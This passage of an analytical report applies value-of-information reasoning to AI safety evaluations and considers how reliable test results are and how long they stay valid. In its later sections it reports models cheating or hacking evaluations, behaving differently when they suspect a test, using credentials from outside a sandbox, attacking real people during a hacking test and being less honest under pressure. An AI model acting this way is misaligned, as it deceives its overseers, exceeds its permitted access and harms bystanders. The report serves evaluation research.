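They also collected forecasts of how each possible test result would change the forecasters' minds, which a value-of-information calculation needs. The test was an uplift trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 27% of those using AI to complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, and the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that half the participants succeeded, the median would rise to 1.3%. For someone who agreed with these medians, the repeat would be useful only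 if the risk at which they would act differently lay roughly between 0.2% and 1.3%.

A developer also needs to know how much a safeguard would reduce the loss. Murray and colleagues' models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so they estimate only the loss without safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates the risk both with and without them. If AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert surveyed put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median fell to 0.4%. These figures imply that the two measures would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

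The same experts were worse at judging what AI systems could do. Most thought no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already had.

### Drawing a set of possible systems

An evaluator could build a rough equivalent of a reservoir ensemble from published test results. This is a sketch, not an established method:

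1. Draw two hidden capability numbers for the new model, based on how recent models vary and how fast they are improving.
2. Use the BenchPress formula to convert them into scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and add a random error as large as its past errors.
3. Draw the model's propensities separately.
4. Draw the strength of each safeguard from the results of earlier red teaming.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and give more weight to the systems that best fit the new model's results so far.

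Suppose the formula predicts a score of 45 on a hacking test and the danger level is 50. With BenchPress's average 90% range of 27 points, about 27% of the systems drawn would score above the danger level. This is close to the 30% chance of a hacking hazard in the four-test example.

The right number of capability factors is uncertain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two worked best for their table, but they cite earlier studies that found one dominant factor across 591 models and three across 29.

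Propensities are worth drawing separately because capability predicts them poorly. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between general ability and safe behaviour was only about 0.10. The three safety factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found could be a starting point, but their benchmarks tested refusals and truthfulness, so sabotage would need its own factor. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a propensity can do harm when it is too weak or too strong, as when a model refuses so little that it helps attackers or so much that it is useless to everyone else. The evaluator would therefore have to define a safe range for some propensities instead of a single danger level.

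Treating a system's propensities as fixed would leave out the effect of the setting. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that unsanctioned behaviour depended significantly on strategic factors in the situation. A system that behaves well in one deployment might not in another, so an evaluator might have to draw a separate propensity for each setting.

The ensemble would also leave out attackers and defenders, so the evaluator would need a risk model to turn abilities into losses. Jackson and colleagues warn that most such models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for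 the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did.

### Hazards that nobody listed

Barros and colleagues assume that the real reservoir lies somewhere within their ensemble. They admit that their method can therefore value information only about "known unknowns", and they call this a fundamental shortcoming of any value-of-information analysis. It follows from Bayes' theorem. If a possible state, s, has a prior probability of zero, its posterior is also zero after any result, x:

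P(s | x) = P(x | s) × 0 / P(x) = 0

A test that could detect only that state would have no calculated value, however serious the danger.

Most of the fields in Westwood's study departed from plan because of surprises underground, so some oil companies' ensembles were probably also too narrow. But the same physics applies to new reservoirs as to old ones, while a new AI model may be able to do something that no earlier model could. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods give lower bounds on the total risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

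A developer can partly correct for this by assigning some probability to an unlisted hazard. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that such a hazard would cause a loss of 100. Open-ended red teaming costs 0.4, finds the hazard half the time and raises no false alarms. Once the developer has found the hazard, preventing the loss costs 2. Red teaming then saves 49 on average when the hazard is present, so it is worth buying if the chance of such a hazard is more than about 0.8%. Nobody can calculate that chance, but people can debate whether it exceeds 0.8%.

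### How the assumed loss changes a test's value

The cyber test in the earlier example was worth 0.88, assuming that an unprotected hacking hazard would cost 10. Keep everything else the same, including the safeguard's cost of 2, and call the loss L. The value of the test before its price is then:

0.27L − 0.82, for L from about 3.04 to 6.67

1.18 − 0.03L, for L from 6.67 to about 39.3

| Assumed loss | Value of the cyber test |
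|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 6.7 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0 |

The test has value only if the loss is between 3.04 and 39.3. Below that range, the developer would not add the safeguard even after an alarm, and above it, the developer would keep the safeguard even after a clean result. The test is worth most near 6.7, where the developer would otherwise be undecided. The upper limit is 13 times the lower one, so a disagreement of more than tenfold, like the one between Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts, can change whether the test appears to have any value.

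A developer who is unsure of the loss, and will still be unsure when deciding, should use the average loss in the calculation. If the loss is equally likely to be 4 or 40, the average is 22 and the test is worth 0.52. Valuing the test at each loss and averaging the results would give only 0.13, because this wrongly assumes the developer will learn the true loss before deciding.

Different harms are also hard to measure on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. The calculation cannot compare a biological test with a test for election manipulation until somebody answers that kind of question. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single measure can capture how informative an evaluation is. The value of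 information is a single measure only if the person using it is willing to put all the losses on one scale.

### Who pays for a mistake

An oil company that builds too large a platform mostly pays for the mistake itself, whereas harm from AI falls largely on other people. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Most of this would fall on victims of fraud and hacking, though an AI developer might bear some of it through lawsuits or lost customers.

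In the example with four tests, suppose the developer bears a fifth of the losses from hacking and biological weapons, but all the losses from sabotage, which harms its own customers. A government counts every loss in full, and both count the full cost of the safeguards.

| Test | Value to the government | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Biology uplift trial | 0.966 | 1.206 |
| Cyber test | 0.88 | 0 |
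| Sabotage test | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cheaper biology test | 0 | 0.58 |

The developer would not add the cyber safeguard even after an alarm, so it has no use for the cyber test. The cheaper biology test is useful to it because a clean result would lower the estimated risk enough, by the developer's own calculation, to justify dropping the biology safeguard. The public would then be worse off than with no test, because dropping the safeguard would add more in expected losses than it saved, and most of those losses would fall on people other than the developer.

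Counting only private losses can therefore lead a developer to run the wrong tests, as well as too few. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would bring its ranking closer to the government's. It also matters who chooses the inputs, because a developer that wanted to avoid the cyber test could justify skipping it with either a very low or a very high estimate of the loss. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought developers should produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators should be able to challenge them.

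### Decisions that do not need exact numbers

A developer can often make a good choice with rough inputs. The cyber test costs 0.4, so it is worth buying for any loss between about 4.5 and 26. The developer only needs to decide whether the loss is in that range.

The same approach works for reliability, as it did for Burdett and Haskett's proposed wells. If the loss is 10 and the test correctly clears 80% of harmless models, the test is worth its price when it detects at least 70% of dangerous ones. If the loss is 20, the test has to detect about 87%.

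The developer can also check which choices stay the same when the losses change. This table shows the value of the four tests if all the losses were half or twice as large.

| Test | Price | Losses halved | Original losses | Losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Cheaper biology test | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology uplift trial | 0.6 | 1.116 | 0.966 | 0.666 |
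| Sabotage test | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.26 |

The cyber test and the uplift trial are worth more than their prices in all three cases, and the cheaper biology test is worthless in all three. The size of the losses affects whether to buy a test only for the sabotage test, so a developer with money for more research on losses should start with the losses relevant to that test.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models may be useful even if their estimates of total damage differ, as long as they rank protective measures in the same order. That is reasonable for safeguards but less so for tests, because doubling every loss leaves the threats in the same order of seriousness yet moves the sabotage test from third place to first. An evaluator therefore has to check the ranking of the tests themselves.

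### Averages and catastrophes

All these calculations use plain averages and so assume indifference to risk (risk neutrality). This is often reasonable for a large oil company, which can make up for a bad field with good ones, but a society cannot make up for a global catastrophe in this way.

Even a risk-neutral calculation can go wrong if the analyst uses a typical loss, such as the median, instead of the average. The two can differ widely in a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. One with the same 90% range as Righetti's estimate would have a median of about 19,000 deaths a year but an average of about 79,000. Murray and colleagues warn that experts find such extreme outcomes hard to judge and suggest modelling them separately.

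Barros and colleagues' method can allow for dislike of risk by scoring each plan as:

score = average value − λ × standard deviation

A higher λ (lambda) means a stronger dislike of risk. If each hazard in the four-test example is considered separately, a λ of 0.2 would reduce the value of the uplift trial from 0.966 to zero, because the developer would keep the biology safeguard whatever the result. The same λ would raise the value of the sabotage test from 0.36 to 0.70, because without that test the developer would have no protection against sabotage. Disliking risk therefore favours tests that could lead to more protection over tests that could only justify removing it.

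Choosing λ is difficult, and the standard deviation is a crude measure of catastrophic risk. A simpler rule is to set a limit on the chance of a catastrophic loss and choose the most valuable tests that meet it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes something similar, with triggers based on percentiles of the estimated risk. If the limit were one in 1,000, the developer could not drop the biology safeguard after a clean uplift trial, since three in 1,000 models would be dangerous ones the trial had missed. Averages are good enough for losses that a developer or society could recover from. For the worst outcomes, a government should set the limit, because most of the people who would bear the loss have no say in the developer's decision.

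## Can a test result be relied on, and for how long?

One lesson Burdett and Haskett drew from their three wells was that "Nature doesn't change with information". A well can change a company's beliefs about a reservoir, but the oil-water contact stays at the same depth. Rock cannot recognise a test and behave differently during it, and nobody retrains it after seeing the result. A well can still mislead, because it samples one spot with imperfect instruments.

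An AI model may behave differently in a test than in real work, and its developer may replace it within months. A test can also become less reliable without the evaluator noticing, but the examples so far used known, constant values for each test's sensitivity and specificity.

### Too little computing effort

AI agents solve more tasks when they can work for longer, because they have room to plan, check their work and fix mistakes. Evaluators usually save money by capping the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that an agent can use on each task. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap in steps to measure the effect. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million.

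A cap on tokens cuts off the hardest tasks first, as the small budgets did in Bova's simulation. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 8 hours, these models would have been below it when tested with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

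The same token cap also becomes more misleading over time because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same cap will tend to underestimate the newest models most.

Evaluators can check for this problem by seeing whether the score is still rising when the model runs out of tokens. If it is, the score is only a lower limit on the model's ability. AISI is using this check to work out "minimum informative budgets" for its tests. Some tests don't need a higher cap. On a health benchmark, for example, every model's score levelled off within the usual limit.

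A higher token cap can be expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, one attempt using 50 million tokens would cost between $400 and $2,000 before discounts for reused text, compared with $20 to $100 for 2.5 million. An evaluator can limit the bill by extending only the runs that have not yet succeeded.

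Prompts and tools also affect test results. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better techniques of this kind improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

### Test material in training, and cheating

A model's training data may include the test questions or very similar ones. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies that make them may be training on it.

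When a model has been trained on a test's material, the effect on the developer's decision depends on the kind of test. On a hacking test, memorised answers can make a harmless model look dangerous, so the developer adds an unnecessary safeguard. On a propensity test, a model trained on the test's scenarios may look better behaved than it would be elsewhere, so the developer may leave out a necessary safeguard.

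Cheating can also raise a capability score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. In the same work, METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks when judging whether agents would attempt harmful actions.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a check of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The company thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger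 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. The 96% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model suspects a test during real work. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, the suspicion would not make tests unrepresentative. In real use, models do sometimes mention being tested, for example after a tool returns an error, according to a discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, which describes an OpenAI testing method.

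Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. The agent's belief about the test's purpose did matter. Its success rate moved substantially in one direction when it was given the correct purpose and in the other when it was given an incorrect one. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so these tests understated how safe the models were.

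A small experiment suggests the opposite for one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They also matter for Mythos 5.2, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards against misuse.

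Developers could measure the effect of evaluation awareness more thoroughly. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test and let that affect a choice. It found such cases in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company said little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An evaluator would need to know both to correct the test's sensitivity.

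If a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens a clean result more than a bad one. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that bad behaviour be treated as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but said it could not conclude that they never would, because it could not rule out an effect of test awareness and had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

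### The cost of trusting a weak test

Most of these problems can reduce a test's sensitivity. In the illustrative example with four tests, the cyber test detected 90% of dangerous models and cleared 80% of harmless ones. Suppose it now detects only 60% of dangerous models. Of 100 models, it still clears 56 harmless ones but misses 12 dangerous ones instead of 3. Dropping the safeguards on these 68 models saves 136, but the 12 dangerous ones cause losses of 120. The net gain is 16, or 0.16 per model, down from 0.88.

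If s is the sensitivity, and the developer drops the safeguard after every clean result, the value of the test before its price is:

value = 1.12 − 2.4 × (1 − s)

This reaches zero when s is about 53%. Below that, a developer who knows the true sensitivity would keep the safeguard whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. But a developer who still believes the test detects 90% of dangerous models would drop the safeguard after a clean result and be worse off than with no test.

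| True sensitivity | Chance of hazard after a clean result | Value if the developer knows the sensitivity | Value if the developer assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 14% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 18% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 21% | 0 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 27% | 0 | −0.56 |

In this example, false alarms reduce the test's value less than missed hazards do, because an unnecessary safeguard means a loss of 2 and a missed hazard a loss of 10. If the sensitivity stayed at 90% but the test correctly cleared only 50% of harmless models, it would still be worth 0.46.

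A developer who is unsure of the test's sensitivity should use the average. If the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, the average is 60% and the test is worth 0.16. But the developer could first check the test on models known to have the hacking ability, then use it if the sensitivity is 90% and keep the safeguard if it is 30%. This would raise the average value to 0.44, so the check is worth up to 0.28, more than the unchecked test.

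### Why more tests may not help

Running several unreliable tests helps less when they share a weakness, because they then tend to miss the same models. Burdett and Haskett's eastern well gave three independent indications, but AI tests often share a token cap, a set of tools or an artificial style that a model can recognise.

Suppose a fault hides the hacking ability in a third of dangerous models. The cyber test misses all of those and detects 90% of the others, so its sensitivity falls to 60%. The table compares ways of responding, assuming that the tests' other errors are independent and that the developer knows about the fault.

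| Tests | Value before price |
|---|---|
| One test with the fault | 0.16 |
| Two tests that share the fault | 0.24 |
| Two tests with 60% sensitivity and independent errors | 0.51 |
| Any number of tests that share the fault | at most 0.60 |
| One test with the fault repaired | 0.88 |

However many tests the developer adds, every test will miss the same 10 dangerous models in every 100. One repaired test is therefore worth more than any number of faulty ones. The second faulty test adds only 0.08 in value and costs 0.4, while the repair is worth 0.72.

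A test may be hard to repair if its fault is that models recognise it as a test. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning or its internal workings, or compare how it behaves in different settings. But *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that none of these methods can be shown to work without data from real deployment. If so, combining several of them before release would not remove the need for that data.

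### How quickly a result goes out of date

The faults and layers that an appraisal well passes through are still there after production starts, although the fluids move and the pressure changes. An evaluation covers one version of a model, and newer versions can follow within months. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with Mythos 5.1 in between.

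Test results can change a lot in five months. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. A developer who still relied on Mythos 5's June result in November would have greatly overestimated how often the newer model did this.

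Better behaviour may not explain the whole fall, since Mythos 5.2 is also more likely to suspect that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on a similar question, whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the July incident because of their training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

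Safeguards can change just as quickly. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

An evaluator cannot assume that the next version of a model will do at least as well as the current one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Even on capability tests, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

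A result can also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on the day of the release, but they were nearly seven weeks old and concerned an early snapshot. METR referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information.

An old result still tells the developer something if the new version resembles the old one. Suppose the cyber test has just come back clean, so the chance of a hacking hazard is 5.1%. With each new release there is a probability p that the hazard's presence or absence carries over. Otherwise the developer knows no more than before the test, and the chance returns to 30%. These numbers are illustrative. After k releases:

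chance of hazard = 30% − 24.9% × pᵏ

This has the same form as the formula for estimating porosity away from a well, with releases in place of distance.

| Releases since the clean result | Chance of hazard if p is 90% | Chance of hazard if p is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 13% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 12% | 21% |

Retesting is worth its price of 0.4 once the chance of the hazard exceeds about 10.5%. The developer should therefore retest at the third release if p is 90%, and at every release if it is 70%. This calculation probably overstates how long a clean result for hacking stays reliable, because models are getting better at hacking and a new version is more likely to gain the ability than to lose it. For the same reason, an alarm about hacking should stay reliable for longer than a clean result.

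Some evaluators would tie tests less closely to releases. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before the public can use it. METR considers periodic risk assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than an assessment of one model at release. A periodic assessment can cover internal models and the company's monitoring, which may change less between versions than a model's behaviour does.

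### Tests that outlast the model

A model is soon replaced, but an evaluator can run the same test on its successor. AISI's analysis of computing effort, for example, covered 11 models on 78 hacking tasks and 20 models on 211 of METR's software tasks. A company can't reuse an appraisal well in this way and has to pay to drill again at the next field.

Reuse can justify a test that would be too expensive for one model. Suppose a test as accurate as the original cyber test costs 2 to build and 0.1 to run, and each new model has a 30% chance of the hazard. The test gains 0.78 per model after running costs, so it recovers its building cost on the third model. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in five months, so a developer could reach that point within months. An outside evaluator could recover the cost sooner by using the test on several companies' models.

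But the test has to stay reliable. If its sensitivity fell by 10 percentage points with each new model, it would be worth 0.78, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.06 on the first four models and nothing after that. The total, 1.68, is less than the cost of building it. If the developer could keep the sensitivity at 90% by spending 0.15 on repairs before each later model, the test would again pay for itself on the third model. A budget for evaluations should therefore include upkeep, such as raising token caps and replacing tasks that have leaked into training data.

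Evaluators can reuse software as well as tasks. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was making parts of its evaluation software freely available. Sharing saves evaluators from rebuilding the same tools, but it can also spread a fault among them if they all keep the same default settings.

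*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method meant to make tests more realistic and reusable. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond in the same situations. This should reduce test recognition, because the situations come from ordinary use, and OpenAI can repeat it for every new model. OpenAI has already used the method to find blind spots in its usual tests and to inform deployment decisions. However, past conversations will not include uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

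A developer can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, and it made other changes to the model's safeguards at the same time, but propensity tests need this kind of evidence, which compares test results with what happened afterwards.

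Outside evaluators usually cannot do this work themselves. As OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private, so much of the most informative evidence is available only to the model's developer. A developer could let outsiders choose the situations and inspect summary results without handing over the conversations. Without such an arrangement, an outside evaluator with money for one more test may do better to check an existing test, for example by rerunning the failed tasks with a higher token cap.
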